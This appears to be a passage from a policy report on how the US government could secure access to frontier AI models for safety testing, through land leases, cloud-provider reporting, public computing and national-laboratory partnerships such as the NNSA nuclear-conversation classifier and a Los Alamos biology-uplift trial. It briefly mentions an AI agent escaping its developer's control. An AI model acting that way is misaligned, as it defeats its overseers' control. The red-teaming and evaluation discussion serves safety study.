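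The same permanence now makes testing harder to require. Once the Energy Department signs a lease without a testing term, a later government can't add one unless the company agrees. It would have to wait until the company wanted something else, such as more land or a second phase. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was concentrating on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Savannah River and Oak Ridge may therefore be better places to introduce a testing term.

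Federal land is valuable mainly if it gets a data centre running sooner. The companies at Paducah plan to invest more than $100 billion. If they pay 8 per cent a year for that money, a month's delay near the end of construction costs them about $670 million. Giving evaluators a model for 30 days would cost far less than that if the developer could do it during construction. So agreeing to the testing would be worthwhile for a site that saved even a month, as long as the developer shared in the saving.

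Local opposition to data centres strengthens the government's position. The administration is using federal land partly to avoid this opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Pounds reports that both counties around Oak Ridge were introducing two-year moratoriums on data centres, though these don't apply inside the city. If more counties do the same, developers will have fewer private sites to choose from.

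Developers have alternatives to federal land for now. At Portsmouth, a developer that disliked the terms of a federal lease could build just outside the site and connect to the same power lines. It could also build abroad, for instance in the UAE, where OpenAI and seven other American companies can already send chips without a licence. Moving abroad might make model weights harder to protect, so a strict testing term in a federal lease could worsen security if it drove developers overseas.

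### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A government could reach more developers through the companies that rent out computing. Much of the world's AI training takes place in data centres owned by a few cloud providers. A provider has to know who its customers are in order to bill them, and it knows how many chips each one uses and for how long. It can also cut a customer off within minutes, whereas a government would need a court order or a new export rule to stop a training run.

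The records allow a rough estimate of a run's size. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 150 days has access to at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations, since each chip can perform about 989 trillion a second. Actual training is much slower. At 40 per cent of full speed the total is just over 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and at 30 per cent it is well under. The provider may be able to narrow the range by measuring electricity use and traffic between the chips. But the customer may have used the chips for part of the 150 days to answer users' questions with an older model.

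The provider usually cannot see what the customer is training, because contracts and encryption block its access to the data, code and weights. Customers would object to losing these protections. Even a provider that could read the weights would have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous. The provider's records therefore can't replace an evaluation, but a government can use them to learn that there is a model to evaluate.

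A developer can hide a large training run by splitting it among several providers, though training across distant data centres is harder. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations.

The bigger gap is that some developers are their own providers. Google, Meta and xAI train their models in their own data centres, so under a duty to check customers they would be reporting on themselves. Developers that rent most of their computing, such as Anthropic, would face outside checks that some of their largest competitors would avoid. Biden's 2023 order dealt with this gap by requiring reports from the owners of large clusters as well as from developers.

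### The 2024 proposal to check foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed using American cloud providers as intermediaries. One part of the proposal came from an order that President Trump signed on his last full day in office in 2021, after foreign hackers had rented American servers to attack American targets. The other part came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

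Under the first part, a provider would have to verify every foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same, and a provider would have to drop any reseller that refused. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

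Under the second requirement, a cloud provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run after learning that the run might produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department would set the technical threshold later. The report would identify the customer and describe the training, but it would not give anyone access to the model.

The proposal was regulation, since providers could not opt out. It also covered only foreign customers, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have rented any amount of computing without triggering a report. The government would have used it mainly to find foreign developers that nobody was watching.

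The bureau took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order the following January. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports, but not the one behind the identity checks, which came from Trump's own 2021 order. In November 2026 the bureau took a different approach to foreign renters, requiring chip licences for large rentals to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

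A purchasing contract could achieve part of this without a new regulation. The Pentagon's joint cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle has a ceiling of $9 billion, 45 times that of its agreement with Anthropic. The Pentagon could ask these companies to tell CAISI when any customer, American or foreign, rents enough chips for a frontier training run. CAISI could then ask the developer to have its model tested. All four providers want to keep government business, and they would disclose only a customer's name and the size of its order, which is far less than handing over a model.

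The providers would be reluctant, however. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and all three sell their own AI, so each would be reporting on a business partner or a rival. Customers might suspect that a provider was using its inspection powers to learn a competitor's secrets. A provider doesn't always protect its investment, since Amazon's researchers exposed the weakness in Fable, but they didn't need cloud records to do it.

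### Public computing for researchers

Governments also give away computing time. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets researchers and teachers in the United States apply to use public supercomputers and commercial clouds. Reviewers judge the proposals, and an allocation typically lasts up to a year. The first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but it did not require anyone to submit a model for testing.

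Part of the pilot's computing came from industry. Microsoft, for example, promised $20 million in cloud credits. Anthropic has $70 billion of spending commitments due within twelve months, which averages about $20 million every two and a half hours. A developer that spends this much would not accept a condition in return for a share of the pilot's computing.

Britain has concentrated more of its public computing in one machine. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which fully opened in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. Researchers and small companies apply for time on it through UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body. An award of 10,000 chip-hours is equivalent to less than two hours on the whole machine.

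OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, roughly 380 times Isambard-AI's power use. The 17 buildings planned around Portsmouth average 472 megawatts each, so an average one would draw as much power as 94 Isambard-AIs. The gap in computing capacity is larger than the gap in power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Isambard-AI would need about seven months to perform 10^26 operations, even if it ran at full theoretical speed and did nothing else.

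Requiring recipients to test their models is less urgent at this small scale, though a university team could still do dangerous work by modifying a model whose weights are public. A funder could reasonably ask such a team to assess the result before publishing it. The assessment would take few resources, and the team couldn't easily get free computing elsewhere.

Public computers may do more for safety by giving testers computing power. The British government gave its AI Security Institute priority access to its public machines, so the institute does not have to rent all its computing power from companies connected to the developers it examines.

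## National laboratories: classified knowledge in exchange for model access

The Energy Department's national laboratories can offer an AI developer a test that it could not legally run by itself, in exchange for access to its model. Many nuclear weapons designers work at these laboratories, especially Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees. American law forbids the designers to share weapons secrets with people who lack a clearance, so a developer cannot simply hire them to explain what its chatbot must not reveal. The laboratories also have decades of unpublished scientific data and some of the world's fastest computers, though a developer that spends billions on computing has little use for a free allocation on a public supercomputer.

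### What the agreements commit each side to

A laboratory and a developer usually work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a memorandum of understanding. A CRADA describes a particular project, including the work, what each side contributes, who owns any inventions and how to handle secret results. A memorandum is normally looser and records what the two sides hope to do together.

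Under either kind of agreement, a developer that agrees to have one model tested has no obligations for its next model unless the text covers later models too. The laboratory has no say over release unless the developer grants it one. The developer chooses what to lend and when, so c is small in the simple bargaining model and these deals are easy to sign.

### A detector for nuclear-weapons conversations

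Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The setting was necessary because a well-informed question about weapon design can itself reveal classified information.

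After a year of this red-teaming, the two sides built a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. NNSA used what its experts had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign.
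3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated test prompts of both kinds. This spared it from showing customers' conversations to the government.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 prompts were benign if the total was close to that.

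Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a 45 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If one in every 1,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, then in 100,000 conversations such a classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works, because the test prompts were drawn from the same agency's examples as the list it is based on, and a real attacker might phrase things differently.

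Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons, but a second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performs well in live use but has published no detection or error rate for real conversations.

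Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers the project "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that Claude can't reveal nuclear secrets that were never in its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model could still help someone by explaining and combining public information. A company may also want to know that a customer is trying to build a bomb, even if Claude's answers are useless. NNSA is in the best position to say how much Claude could help. Anthropic's account gives no results from the year of red-teaming, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the safeguard.

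Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The government could have tried to bargain by giving its list only to developers that submitted their models for red-teaming. But that would be a weak threat, because NNSA wants every chatbot to have this protection, and withholding the list would make an uncooperative developer's model less safe.

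The government put the partnership in doubt because of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance, although the company and the government agreed on the project itself. After President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts with the company and uses of its products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own systems, but it would need the government's help to update the list.

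### Novices in a Los Alamos laboratory

OpenAI worked with Los Alamos on testing whether a chatbot can help an unskilled person do biology. Earlier tests had mostly asked people to write plans. In one of them, OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to making a biological threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. But someone who can describe an experiment may still fail to carry it out. OpenAI announced in July 2024 that the Los Alamos evaluation would use real laboratory tasks and GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images.

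*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers in early trials found the talking version distracting, and that it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, which the volunteers used by typing.

The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use o1. Each person had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

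| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The groups were tiny, so the impressive result in the first row could be due to chance. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without o1, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26 per cent of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with o1 improving people's skills. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had made the bolder claim that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the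 skills of novice actors".

A much larger trial outside the national laboratories also left the question open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase how many completed the tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

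Results from computer work and bench work can differ widely. The review cites another 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biological tasks done entirely on a computer. Developers have released much stronger models since these trials, so the bench results are no reassurance about current ones.

The Los Alamos trial used no secrets. This matters for bargaining because the procedure is common in biology, and a university with willing volunteers could have run it. Classified knowledge might help testers choose tasks that resemble a real threat, but a developer could get this kind of evaluation elsewhere. The terms also favoured OpenAI, which supplied the models and technical advice while Los Alamos paid for the research from its own funds.

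Such trials also take too long for a release to wait for them. The full paper appeared 17 months after the project was announced and about a year after o1 went on sale. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that at least 100 people might need to use the AI in a test meant to represent a very determined attacker. If each person took three days and the control group were the same size, testers would have to supervise 20 people every day, including weekends, to finish within the 30 days allowed by the June 2026 order. They would also need time beforehand for ethical review and choosing a suitable task.

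The researchers therefore recommend a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people, then automated tests of those points, which anyone can run on each new model. A national laboratory could host the trials and update the tests, and developers would only occasionally have to lend it a model.

### A task force without its own lever

In November 2024 the Commerce Department founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by what is now CAISI, to bring this scattered expertise together. The first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, ten national laboratories took part, and the members were to develop tests, assess risks and red-team models together.

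The task force continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. As NIST describes it, the task force has no agreements of its own with developers, so it presumably relies on CAISI for access to unreleased models. This arrangement makes sense because developers deal with one office, which can call on a weapons designer or a virologist when needed. NIST's announcement, updated in May, lists no completed tests.

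Few people have the knowledge this testing requires. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed between 300 and 400 NNSA workers, then tried to bring some of them back (Natter 2025, *Dismissed nuclear bomb specialists recalled by Energy Department*). Natter doesn't say whether any of them tested AI, but they included people who design and maintain nuclear weapons, and the government can't quickly train and clear replacements. Testing AI also takes such specialists away from weapons work.

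The laboratories' expertise also covers only some of the dangers. It is indispensable for nuclear weapons and useful for chemical and biological ones, but a weapons designer has no special insight into why an AI agent escapes its developer's control, the kind of incident that led to the White House accord in September 2026.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's biggest AI partnership, the Genesis Mission, has a different purpose. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 to speed up science by connecting the laboratories' supercomputers, data and automated equipment to AI models. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the department to work with companies through CRADAs and similar agreements.

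The order requires these partnerships to address data and model sharing, ownership of discoveries, trade secrets, cybersecurity and the vetting of prospective users. None of the terms requires a company to have its model tested for dangerous abilities. The safeguards are meant to protect the government's data and computers from people who should not have access, so a vetted scientist could use an untested model without breaking any of them.

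On December 18 the Department of Energy announced memoranda with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) says that the signatories had either expressed interest or already had projects with the department. It does not mention any terms on testing.

EnergyNow (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to put its models into the laboratories' research environments, while Anthropic offered Claude and a team of engineers to build agents and other tools for the scientists. In return, the companies get demanding users and a chance to learn how their products perform in advanced research. Access to the laboratories' data may be worth more to them, depending on later agreements. Anthropic wrote that it "aspires" to expand its work with the department and described "potential future arrangements",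 which suggests that much remained to be negotiated.

Money is not what draws AI companies to the national laboratories. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the order could not provide new funds. They think its early work fits a $150 million appropriation for AI models that the Department of Energy could use until September 2026. Anthropic took in more than that on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

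The department could have asked for testing when it signed the memoranda. Google, Microsoft and xAI had no testing agreement with CAISI until the following May. If the memoranda had required one, CAISI might have been able to test their models five months earlier, though a company might also have signed a vaguer memorandum or none at all. The department's 2026 purchasing terms require suppliers to describe their red-teaming on request, but they exclude the contracts for running the laboratories.

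Future agreements about data offer a better opportunity. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that combining large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories could make it easier to cause harm as well as speed up medicine. They also note that the government had not finished replacing its rules on dangerous biological research. A laboratory could share its unpublished data on the condition that developers submit any model trained on it for testing before release, including a version without safeguards. Developers couldn't get the data elsewhere, and the tests would address a danger that the data might have increased. The condition wouldn't apply to developers that used only public data.

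### Laboratories as customers

Livermore is an example of how a laboratory that tests AI models can come to depend on them. By February 2026 Claude was available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). If Genesis succeeds, it will increase this dependence, because scientists will build agents and routine procedures around particular models.

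A laboratory that relies on a model has reasons to test it leniently. A bad result might interrupt the laboratory's own research or embarrass the officials who chose the product. The laboratory's threat to end a partnership also becomes less credible as switching models becomes harder. But scientists who use a model every day learn a lot about its faults and may notice problems that a short evaluation would miss. Laboratories could keep this benefit and reduce the conflict of interest by having CAISI choose the tests and pay the testers, so that the managers who use the model don't control the result.

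### Independent assessors for the June order

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed using another set of government-funded researchers to make the June 2026 order's process more independent. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but this is a weak check because the director still makes the final decision.

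Liu wants the Pentagon to name federally funded research and development centres as assessors. The government funds these organisations to do long-term research for it, and many national laboratories have the same status. Liu suggests centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, rather than Energy Department laboratories. This choice is reasonable because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, but nuclear or biological tests would still need the laboratories.

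The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. This gives them an advantage over the auditors whom companies will hire under the White House accord. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. Liu admits that another layer of review would take time and money but expects both to be manageable, since the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

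Those contracts also limit the assessors' independence, because an assessor that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of the department that funds it. Anthropic, which is still fighting the Pentagon in court, would have particular reason to doubt such an assessor. The comparison with FedRAMP is imperfect, because cloud companies can read the requirements that FedRAMP assessors apply, while the cyber benchmark is classified. Liu does recommend publishing the criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

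The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department. It would be less tied to the Pentagon and could support CAISI directly, but Commerce would have to find money for it and hire specialists whom developers also want. The existing centres could start sooner. A sensible compromise would be to use them now and have CAISI, instead of the Pentagon, assign the work and receive the results.

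Even with better assessors, developers could refuse to take part, because under a voluntary framework a company "can walk away at any time", as the think tank Third Way puts it. Cooperating also does not guarantee better treatment. Third Way says the officials who learned of Fable's weakness before the June order against Anthropic had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. If the Commerce Department had to consider an assessor's report before restricting a model, the report would be more useful to the developer, who would also have a reason to keep submitting new models.
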